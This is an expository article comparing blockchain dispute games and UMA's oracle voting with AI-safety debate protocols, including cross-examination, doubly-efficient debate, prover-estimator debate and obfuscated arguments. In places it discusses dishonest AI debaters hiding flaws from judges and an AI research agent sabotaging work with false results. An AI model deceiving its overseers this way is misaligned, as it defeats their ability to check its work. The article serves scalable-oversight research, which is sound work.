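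An example is the circuit (a or b) and (c or d), where c is 1 and the other inputs are 0. Alice correctly says that the output is 0 and points to "a or b". Bob has to choose a or b, the judge finds a 0, and Alice wins. If she had pointed to "c or d" by mistake, Bob would have chosen c and won.

In this game the judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The game is therefore excellent for shallow circuits and terrible for deep ones. Here is how the methods compare for a computation of about 2²⁰ steps or gates:

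| Method | Moves or rounds | What the players write | What the judge reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bisection between two operators | 20 rounds | One hash each per round | 40 hashes and the evidence for one step |
| Cross-examination | One list and one reply | About a million gate values, then a gate number | 23 bits |
| Depth game, balanced circuit | 20 moves | One bit per move | 21 bits |
| Depth game, one long chain | About a million moves | One bit per move | About a million bits |

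Bisection and cross-examination are more similar than they look. Truebit's proposer can reduce the number of rounds by posting more intermediate states in each, and posting all of them would take only one round. That would be practical for a circuit, where each gate's value is a single bit, but a program's state can take up gigabytes, so dispute games use hashes. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe a version for a computation with a few large layers. Both sides reveal their hashed intermediate results at once, and the blockchain reruns the first layer on which they differ.

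Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. The debaters hold an ordinary PSPACE debate, but Alice calculates the verdict in the judge's place. She writes out every gate of the calculation, and Bob points to a faulty one. The judge therefore needs to read only a constant multiple of log n bits to decide any PSPACE question of n bits. Conversely, any question a judge can decide by reading so few bits belongs to PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an added hint that depends only on the question's length.

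It would be hard to do much better. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places it might look, so a question that depends on all n of its bits needs at least log₂ n reads. Letting the judge choose which bits to read at random and be wrong a third of the time saves at most three reads.

For a question of a million bits, the judge needs to read at least around 20 bits of the debate. If the judge's calculation takes n³ gates for an n-bit question, the upper bound from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is about 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 bits, which is still a tiny fraction of the debate. They are therefore too optimistic when they say that the judge needs only around 20 reads, however hard the question is.

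The result doesn't transfer easily to human judges, because cross-examining the judge's calculation requires everyone to know its circuit, and nobody can write down a person's judgement as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave opaque judges, including large language models, as an open problem. The unit of measurement is also a little misleading, since a person might need an hour to decide whether one statement about a program follows from another.

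### Competing provers

The two designs are similar because both descend from the same branch of complexity theory. Chandra and colleagues' 1981 work on alternating Turing machines already contained the idea of unbounded provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz later introduced refereed games, in which one prover argues for yes and another for no, and the verifier exchanges private messages with each.

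*Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) recounts Feige and Kilian's result that one round of such a refereed game can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the game can decide exactly those in EXP, the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger. With the same number of rounds, debate can decide only the questions in PSPACE, because both debaters see everything. In a refereed game, a prover doesn't know what the verifier has asked the other side, which makes it harder for the prover to adapt its lies.

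Kol and Raz applied these ideas to computations that people might run in practice. Their client gives a job to two or more "competing clouds" and can find the right answer if at least one is honest. For a circuit of depth d, a game of r rounds needs communication of about d^(1/r) times a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. If the depth is a million, the first factor is 1,000,000 for one round, 1,000 for two and 100 for three. The honest clouds need only polynomial computing power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum independently reached a similar one-round result with the same motivation, and their refereed delegation is the basis of today's dispute games.

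Papers in both fields acknowledge this ancestry. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes disputes on Arbitrum and Optimism as refereed games, and *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) traces rollup disputes to refereed delegation. On the AI side, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cite Feige and Kilian as well as the work on delegation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) discusses debate alongside delegated computation.

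None of these papers seems to compare rollup disputes with AI debate point by point. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) comes closest. It mentions that a refereed delegation protocol is in commercial use and discusses AI debate a few paragraphs later, but it calls debate's methods and goals "very different" from its own.

Their methods seem fairly similar, and one of their protocols is essentially the prime-counting debate. A prover states the sum of a function over a huge set and over each half of the set. The other prover says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until the learner can check a single value.

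The goals differ. Canetti and colleagues want to find out which of two models is more accurate, for example at predicting how proteins interact, when checking a prediction requires an expensive experiment. In their simplest protocol, the learner sends both provers the same sample of proteins and asks for the models' predictions and the true results. If the provers disagree, the learner checks one disputed value itself and believes the prover that got it right. This is a refereed game about a quality claim, and the learner runs at most one experiment. But the honest prover must already know the true results, and the company's challengers would not.

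### The two designs side by side

The following comparison is based on the rules of the two games:

| | Optimistic dispute game | AI safety via debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who speaks | The proposer and anyone who puts up a bond to challenge | Two AI systems chosen by the developer, often copies of one model |
| What binds earlier statements | Hash commitments on a public record | The transcript, and a judge who penalises changes of argument |
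| How the dispute shrinks | By searching the steps of a computation | By choosing one line of argument to pursue |
| Who decides | A smart contract or a committee | A person, or a model trained to predict the person's verdict |
| What losing costs | Money | Reward in training |
| What happens by default | The output becomes final when the challenge window closes | In training, every answer faces an opponent; afterwards, the agent's answer stands |
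| What the result is for | Settling whether one output stands | Training the agent to give better answers |

The dispute shrinks more predictably in a dispute game than in a debate because the computation already has a fixed structure, such as the layers of a language model in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*. An argument about whether a program is safe has no such structure, so Alice has to choose how to divide it, and a dishonest Alice will choose the division that best hides her mistake.

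Earlier statements are also easier to enforce in a dispute game. A proposer who has posted a hash can't change the data behind it, but in a debate Alice can use a vague word in her first statement and decide what it meant after hearing Bob's reply. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) suggests a tool that would help. If the verifier controls the machine that an AI system runs on, it can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The system then can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. The paper uses this to check a single AI system without assuming a truthful opponent.

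The two games also treat the loser differently. *Hollow Victory* (2025) models a rollup dispute in which both sides add a further deposit when the dispute begins. Losing that deposit punishes one proposer or challenger but doesn't improve the model that wrote the output. In debate, losing changes the debater's parameters, which affects how it answers later questions. A single wrong verdict therefore does little harm in debate as long as most verdicts are right, but in a dispute game it can finalise a false result or cost an honest party money.

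Finally, debate resembles an optimistic dispute game once the agent is trained. The agent then answers without a debate, so people accept its answers by default, but there is no challenge window and no bond.

### An honest challenger or a trained one

A dispute game over an execution claim needs one honest participant. That participant can follow a simple program that reruns the computation, compares the results and answers the referee's questions. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* summarises the usual argument that anyone who doubts such a participant exists can become one by running the program on a laptop. It then argues that current dispute systems all fall short of this ideal.

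Nobody can write down the honest debater's strategy in the same way. The PSPACE theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but training has to find it. Irving and colleagues hope that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network step by step, will bring the debaters close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. But they warn that both agents might learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Developers can reduce this risk by training agents against older versions of their opponents, but that isn't guaranteed to work.

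*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The argument that the agent is safe requires that it has become good at debate through training, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, and that it stays honest in use. The first requirement has no counterpart in a dispute game, where an honest challenger doesn't have to learn anything.

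Lechner and colleagues studied the learning problem for debaters who don't know how the judge decides, only that the judge belongs to a known class. In each round, the debaters receive a new question, propose an answer, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases debaters who play against each other cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A likely reason is that an opponent who wants the judge to reject an answer has little reason to make arguments that would reveal how the judge decides.

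They also found that learning can be very sensitive to a judge's mistakes. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct a problem that the best deterministic learner can solve with d mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. With d = 5 and k = 100, that is about 500, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, 100 wrong labels would lead to only about 130 mistakes on a similarly difficult problem. These problems are built to be hard, so they don't show that debate would fail with real language models, but they do show that a proof about perfect play can't settle whether training will work.

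Li and colleagues have brought debate closer to the stronger guarantee of a dispute game. In an earlier debate protocol, Bob had a winning reply to every dishonest strategy Alice might choose, but the right reply could depend on her strategy in complicated ways. The new protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. This seems a real improvement, but the protocol covers only questions that the debaters can divide into parts in a suitably robust way, and training still has to produce a debater that plays the honest strategy.

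Ability also matters more in debate than in a dispute game. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, debate assumes that the two AI models are equally capable and that one is truthful, which may be unrealistic. An ordinary laptop can defeat a supercomputer in a dispute over a computation that both can run, but a weak, honest debater has no such protection against a stronger opponent who is good at making false arguments. If the two debaters are copies of one model, as in self-play, they are likely to share blind spots.

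### A volunteer or an assigned opponent

Debate has a clear advantage over a dispute game because the developer gives every answer an opponent during training, so someone always checks. The opponent has a reason to look for mistakes even if the last thousand answers were right. A dispute game starts only if someone chooses to challenge a result. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that fast and cheap dispute procedures achieve nothing unless at least one honest and diligent validator is watching and motivated enough to start a dispute. Otherwise, a false result becomes final and looks exactly like a correct one.

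A drawback of assigning opponents is that every training debate takes computing power and needs a verdict, whereas an undisputed output in a dispute game needs no referee. Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates.

An assigned opponent's objections are also less informative than a challenger's. A challenger in a dispute game loses money if the objection fails, so the objection itself is evidence that something is wrong. In the version of debate that Lechner and colleagues analyse, the second debater always argues against the first debater's answer, even when that answer is right. The judge therefore learns nothing from the objection's existence and has to rely on its content. Irving and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting both debaters give the same answer, but the debaters still compete to win.

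For the audit report, this means Bob will probably say something about the program whether or not he has found the bug at line 1,204, whereas a volunteer who found nothing would normally stay silent. Bob's reason for looking doesn't matter if he can show the judge a script that withdraws the money twice. But the judge has no single step to check if Bob can only say that some step in Alice's long argument must be wrong.

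## When the flaw in an argument is too hard to locate

A challenger that has rerun a disputed computation can tell which half contains a wrong step by comparing the proposer's midpoint state with its own. This comparison is as easy for a complicated program as for a simple one.

Bob has no such help when Alice argues that the company's program is safe. She chose the steps of her argument, so he can't rerun anything to see where his version departs from hers. If he analyses the program independently, his steps will be different and in a different order, and none will correspond to the midpoint of her argument. He may have excellent reasons to think her conclusion is false and still not know which half of her argument to attack.

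### Knowing that a flaw exists without finding it

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates that the OpenAI team behind cross-examination held between people, in front of human judges. The team fixed several weaknesses in the rules but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might seriously limit both debate and iterated amplification, a related proposal in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for AI assistants.

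*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains the problem with an example about prime numbers, which it credits to Barnes. The example works because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For instance, if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 isn't prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea, and a laptop can apply it to a 600-digit number almost instantly. But if that number is the product of two random 300-digit primes, no known method can find those primes in a reasonable time.

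Suppose Alice claims such a number, x, is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she claims there is no factor between 2 and √x. She splits this range in half and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob has run the Miller–Rabin test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which. He picks a half, Alice splits it again, and they continue for about 1,000 rounds until one number is left. The judge divides x by that number, finds a remainder, and declares Alice the winner. To beat her, Bob would have had to guess the correct half hundreds of times in a row.

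Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She can run the same test as Bob, so both can know that her argument contains a false claim, but neither can locate it. This is consistent with the PSPACE result, which assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and could therefore factor x.

With primes, Bob could show the judge his test result instead of attacking Alice's argument. Most questions have no such conclusive test. For example, Bob might notice that customers' balances don't add up after a month of simulated trading, which suggests that the program has a bug somewhere. Alice can then ask him which of her 2,000 claims is wrong.

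If the judge rules against Alice whenever Bob has doubts, the judge will reject some true arguments. Alice could make exactly the same argument if x really were prime, and Bob would fail to find a flaw because there wasn't one. Ruling for Alice whenever nobody finds a flaw would let some false arguments through, so each of the proposed solutions restricts the arguments she can use.

### Writing out every step

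One solution is to give the debaters an agreed trace again. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from a procedure that everyone accepts, which can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. Some of the steps require a person to answer a question. The paper models this person as an oracle, which answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

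Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the results of the rest. Alice follows the instructions and writes down every step, including her reason for each study she leaves out. Bob checks her work and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. This is cross-examination in which some of the steps are human judgements.

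If the procedure takes T steps, an honest debater can win with work proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions a person has to answer doesn't grow with T. In the 2018 version of debate, the honest side might have needed exponentially many steps. Bisection also works here, because Bob can follow the same instructions as Alice and compare his midpoint with hers.

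People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, such as 0.75. The debaters then draw an answer at random. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If Alice's number is 0.62 and Bob's is 0.81, the sum is 1.43, leaving 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the answer is yes. The numbers come from separate copies of the two models, so neither debater can adjust its number to fit the other's. The result is random as long as one debater chooses its number randomly, which stops Alice from claiming that 100 coin tosses all came up heads.

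If Bob thinks Alice's figure of 0.75 is wrong, he stops the debate and human raters answer the question. Alice wins if the share of raters who say yes is close enough to 0.75. It has to be very close, because small errors can build up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that shifting all the probabilities by some small amount changes the chance of a final yes by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers needed is then proportional to K², however long the procedure is.

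That number can still be enormous. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question and compare the result with Alice's figure to within 1/600. A better analysis could probably reduce that number a lot, but any method would need hundreds of thousands of answers to measure opinion that precisely. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning each debate, so the debaters would have to repeat it to get a reliable verdict. If everyone gave the same answer to each question, the judge would need only a handful of answers.

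A more basic limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For software, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism. Alice can't write out her argument about the factors of x, because it would need around 10³⁰⁰ divisions. She could write out a Miller–Rabin test, in which Bob would easily find any false step. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding every argument too long to write down, even correct ones.

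### Letting Bob state his doubts as probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, allows arguments that are too long to write out. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick one of these smaller claims and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

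Suppose Alice splits the range up to √x into ten parts and says that none contains a factor of x. Bob replies that exactly one does, with each part equally likely. By his account, each of Alice's ten claims has a 90% chance of being true, but they cannot all be true. If she picks one part and says that 90% is too low, she is probably right, but Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten, he will probably be off by 1 point, and after five splits in total, by 0.001 points.

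If the judge decided at that stage, Alice would probably gain 0.00001 of the final stake. But there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that she has chosen the part with the factor, and then she loses almost the whole stake, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules, Bob had to find the false claim. Now Alice has to find a bad estimate, and she can't, because she knows no more than Bob does about where the factor is.

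The full scoring system has two more parts. At the start, Alice receives a small reward that depends on how well Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer. In each later round, Bob's estimates for the smaller claims imply a probability for the claim Alice has just split. Alice gains if this probability differs from his previous estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. These gains and losses grow every round, so an honest Alice who exposes an inconsistency in Bob's estimates late in the debate can recover everything she lost earlier.

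Bob can also use this method dishonestly by claiming that one of the ten parts contains a factor when x is prime. He will again be off by only 10 points on each part. An honest Alice would earn almost nothing from this argument. She needs a stable argument to be sure of a worthwhile reward.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, picking one at random and making it false gives each claim a 10% chance of being wrong but is certain to change the conclusion, so ρ = 10. With 1,000 such claims, ρ = 1,000. After d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake. For five rounds, this is about 1/4,000 if ρ is 4 and one millionth if ρ is 10, so training becomes very slow when arguments are less stable.

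The protocol can defeat false arguments without stability. If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses on average, whether or not her conclusion is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents this as erring on the side of safety, which is reasonable, but it means that some true answers can't win even if both debaters know they are true.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. The developers would therefore need to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. After successful training, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly, but the judge may still pick the wrong winner in a particular debate.

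An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

The corrected theorem limits how much more computing power Bob needs than Alice, but the limit is very high for realistic arguments. If Alice splits each claim into q parts, Bob's work can grow in proportion to 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. With ρ = 4, five rounds and wrong answers on up to 5% of questions, the bound includes another factor of about 170 billion. These are upper limits, so an actual Bob might need much less. But the proof constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody has during training, so it doesn't show that training would produce him.

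### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li and colleagues use the same idea of stability in a simpler game, where Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. In their example, an AI agent has done a social science project that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the correct, published papers in the field support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the assumption. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers really support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to suspect any particular paper, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she lied about. Ten independent picks would expose her 94% of the time.

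If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to create a false majority. Checking one of those 50 papers at random would find the lie only 2% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new protocol, Bob can win immediately, without checking them all, by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the ρ in prover-estimator debate. Each smaller claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, a reversal takes 17 errors, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, one error is enough, so each paper gets a weight of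 1 and ρ is 50. Bob picks claims with probabilities proportional to their weights, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

To defend the claim he picked, Alice then has to split it again. After d rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is true. If the original answer is false, the last claim is false with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so catching a lie takes on the order of ρᵈ debates.

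If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones five times, the full argument ends in 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, separate claims. With ρ = 4, one debate in 4⁵ = 1,024 catches a false answer on average, and about 4,700 debates catch it 99% of the time. The saving depends heavily on how large a majority Alice claims at each level:

| Supporting papers claimed, out of 99 | Lies needed for a false majority | ρ, rounded | ρ⁵ |
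| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50 | 2 | 32 |
| 66 | 17 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 65,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |

If all 99 claims had to be true at every level, ρ would be 99, and random debates would be no better than checking all 9.5 billion claims.

The protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, and its guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Bob's job is also much easier, because he has to understand how Alice's argument fits together but never has to decide whether any of her claims are true. Alice has the harder task of finding an argument with a low ρ and being able to answer every question in it.

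Alice's argument about the factors of x fails immediately because it depends on every range being free of factors. If x is prime, she can use a different argument. The Miller–Rabin test uses a randomly chosen number called a base, and a number that isn't prime fails for at least three quarters of the possible bases. The debaters could agree to accept x as prime if it passes for more than half of 100 random bases. An honest Alice says it passes for all 100. It would take 50 errors to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 2. If x isn't prime, around 75 or more of her claims will be false, and Bob will probably pick one of them on his first try.

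Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better for the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box. If ρ is at least 4 at every split and there are five levels, Bob and the judge together have to ask at least 1,004 questions about human judgement to be right 99% of the time. This holds even if they can see the entire argument and cooperate fully. If they ask fewer questions, there is always some set of changed answers that they would probably miss and that would reverse the conclusion. The result assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the argument are different.

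Doubly-efficient debate is still subject to this limit because, although its judge needs only one human answer, Bob first has to check the whole argument himself. Bob and the judge could avoid the limit if they knew how human judgement worked internally, as a verifier can when it has a program's code, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible. They leave open whether Bob could do better by exploiting Alice's limited computing power.

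### Doing without an opponent

If Bob only makes random checks, the judge might be able to make them instead. *How to Avoid Debate* develops protocols with one prover and no opponent. Complexity theorists already had powerful single-prover protocols, but these require an explicit program and don't work in general when the computation includes a black box such as human judgement. If the result depends on every human answer, the judge has to check them all. The paper therefore considers two special cases.

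In one of them, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. Suppose a model has predicted what a lawyer would say about each of 100,000 details in a long legal contract. The model commits to its list of questions and answers with a Merkle root, then gives a short cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the stated conclusion. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks a lawyer about them.

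With ε = 1%, the lawyer answers 200 questions, whether the list has 100,000 or 10 million entries. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the judge misses every error at most 13.5% of the time, and asking about 460 questions reduces this to 1%. If no more than 1% are wrong, the conclusion is right anyway. This assumes the model can't break the cryptography. The paper also has a version that is secure against a model with unlimited computing power, but it takes more questions and rounds.

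*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgements, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. Designers could also add robustness by asking several people or rephrasing the question. This helps with careless mistakes, but not with a clause that everyone would overlook. The paper leaves it to future experiments to find out which real tasks are robust enough.

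The other special case needs only one question and no robustness, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from limited powers of its inputs. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at no more than D points, so if the model lies about even one answer, a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal it. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance of missing the lie is about 3 in 10³³.

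Any database can be converted into this form, but the random point will almost never correspond to a real entry. Somebody has to calculate the polynomial's value there, which could mean reading the whole database. A person couldn't answer a question about such a point, so this method looks much more useful for checking facts in a database than human judgements.

Both methods also need a complete description of the computation from the start, whereas in debate Alice can work out how to split each claim as she goes. *How to Avoid Debate* lists as an open problem the case where nobody can describe the computation. The gap is serious because it covers many of the tasks people most want to give AI systems, including finding every exploitable bug in a program.

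### What the audit report would have to contain

None of these protocols can test a bare statement that the company's program has no exploitable bug. The operator would also have to post an argument for it and commit to that argument before the challenge window opens.

Doubly-efficient debate would require an argument that covers the whole program in steps a person could check. If each of the 2,000 lines took ten steps and each step took a minute to check, a human challenger would need 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. An AI challenger could read the argument far more quickly, and the referee would have to examine only one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar setup for models that have finished training. People would trust Alice's output unless Bob pointed out a flaw, and no human would take part. Unlike a volunteer challenger, Bob would check every output.

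The operator would find it much harder to make the argument stable. A program is safe only if all of its parts are safe, so an argument with one claim for each line has ρ = 2,000. If only the claim about line 1,204 is false, checking one claim at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that Alice should support claims about code with enough tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. For example, the operator could report that the program passes 100 tests and that any exploitable bug would make it fail at least 25. If the program has such a bug, rerunning one test at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the false report.

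However, the argument now depends on the claim that any bug would cause 25 failures. The double withdrawal happens only when two requests arrive close together, so the program could pass all 100 tests if none of them tried this. A challenger would have to dispute the claim about the tests' coverage, which, like the original report, covers every possible attack. The operator could give a machine-checkable proof for some of it, as the paper suggests for mathematical claims, and leave the less precise claims to debate.

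The rules of the dispute game would have to change too. At present, a challenger wins by leading the referee to a faulty step. Li and colleagues propose letting a challenger also win by showing that the argument is too fragile, even without knowing of any bug. For simple arguments, a program could confirm the fragility from how the claims fit together. A challenger could probably win this way against most security reports, including many correct ones.

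Prover-estimator debate is less suitable for a challenge window because it guarantees good answers only on average. This may be enough for training a model, but the company is relying on one report. Li and colleagues' protocol covers individual reports, but a challenger might have to follow thousands of paths through the argument. Doing this in public, with the operator replying on a blockchain at every step, could easily take longer than seven days.

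The operator could avoid the delay by committing to the model and settings that produce its replies, as EigenAI's operators already do for ordinary outputs. If the model's weights were public, challengers could question their own copies in private and post only a false claim the model made, along with the line of questioning that led to it. An ordinary dispute game could settle whether the operator's model made that claim, but the referee would still have to decide whether the claim was false.

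## Who decides the last step: token voters, committees and debate judges

A challenger who questions the operator's model might end up disputing one claim, such as "no second withdrawal can get past the check on line 1,190". If the challenger has a script that withdraws the money twice, a smart contract can run it and settle the dispute. Without such a script, the challenger has only an argument, and somebody has to read the code and judge whether the claim is true.

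Committee members in EigenAI and TAO compare computed results, so honest members should reach the same verdict. But people who read the same fifteen lines of code can honestly disagree, and neither protocol provides a way to determine which of them is right.

Optimistic oracles already face this problem with large sums at stake. An oracle is a service that reports facts about the outside world to smart contracts. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses the optimistic oracle UMA to decide who gets paid.

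### From a bonded answer to a vote

A request to UMA contains a question in ordinary language, instructions for answering it, a reward and the size of the bond. A proposer posts an answer with the bond, which was $750 on Polymarket when CoinDesk (2025) described the process. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that the challenge window lasts between two hours and two days. If nobody disputes the answer during the window, the proposer gets the reward and the bond back. A challenger must also post a bond. If the dispute succeeds, the challenger gets that bond back along with part of the proposer's.

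People who have staked UMA's token decide disputes, with votes weighted by the number of tokens. They submit encrypted votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24 hours. They can answer yes, no or unknown, or say that the proposer answered too early. An answer needs 65% of the staked tokens to win; otherwise the question moves to the next round. UMA's *DVM 2.0* lets voters remove spam by leaving a question unresolved for four rounds.

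Few answers reach a vote. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, retrieved 140,582 events from Polymarket in October 2025 and found that 558 of them, or 0.4%, were disputed. Sports accounted for 31.5% of the disputed events, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%. The disputed markets had a combined trading volume of $972 million.

Many of these disputes are fairly easy to decide. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the time set in the market's rules, which a voter can see from a timestamp.

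### Paying voters to agree with each other

In a dispute over an execution claim, the loser forfeits money because the referee has found a faulty step, whereas UMA's voters forfeit money for being in the minority. According to UMA's guide for voters (2024), "The correct vote is determined by what the consensus of voters chose."

This rule assumes that the truth is a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If millions of viewers saw a team win a match, a voter who can't talk to the others will expect them to name that team. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, compares the vote to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which each judge tries to guess whom the other judges will pick. Which description applies depends on how obvious the truth is.

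In December 2024, UMA's penalty for missing a vote or voting with the minority was 0.05% of the voter's stake. The majority shares the proceeds. Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens and has studied the evidence closely enough to be sure that the answer is No. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that most of the others will vote Yes. Being in the minority costs her 5 tokens. If minority voters and absentees together hold a fifth of the stake, being in the majority earns her 5 × 20/80 = 1.25 tokens. Her expected gains are:

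- voting Yes: 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 tokens
- voting No: 0.2 × 1.25 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.75 tokens

The voter does better by voting for the answer she knows is false. How sure she is of the truth affects the two sums only if it gives her evidence about the other voters.

UMA encrypts votes partly to stop lazy voters from copying others. However, UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* directs voters to public channels on Discord, a chat service, where people discuss each dispute at length. A large token holder can announce a position there before anyone votes, and other voters can copy it even though the ballots are encrypted.

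Someone could also bribe the voters. UMA's *Known Issues* describes a variation on an attack devised by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In Buterin's version, the briber promises that anyone who votes for the false answer and loses will receive slightly more than the winners do. Voting for the false answer then pays at least as well as voting for the true one, whatever the others do. If everyone accepts the offer, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing.

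UMA's main defence is that an attack would lower the price of its token. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stake, and UMA expects the token to lose much of its value in that week if voters holding 65% of the stake have just backed a false answer. Liu and colleagues object that this loss isn't tied to how much an attacker can win in a particular market and doesn't compensate the people who lost their bets.

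Liu and colleagues propose estimating how much someone could gain from a false market outcome and accepting a vote only if controlling it would require at least that much stake. Anyone who thought the vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could take the stake of those who voted for the false answer. Liu and colleagues prove that manipulation would then be unprofitable, assuming the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer. That assumption seems reasonable for most bets on public events, but much less so for a claim about 2,000 lines of code.

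### A deal that nobody had signed

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Between 24 and 25 March, the price of Yes, which traders read as a probability, rose from 9% to 100%, although CoinDesk found that the two countries had reached no official agreement. According to Liu and colleagues, someone proposed Yes too early, someone else challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters accepted it anyway.

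Many users blamed a "whale", a holder of a large number of tokens. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identifies an account called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and voted Yes.

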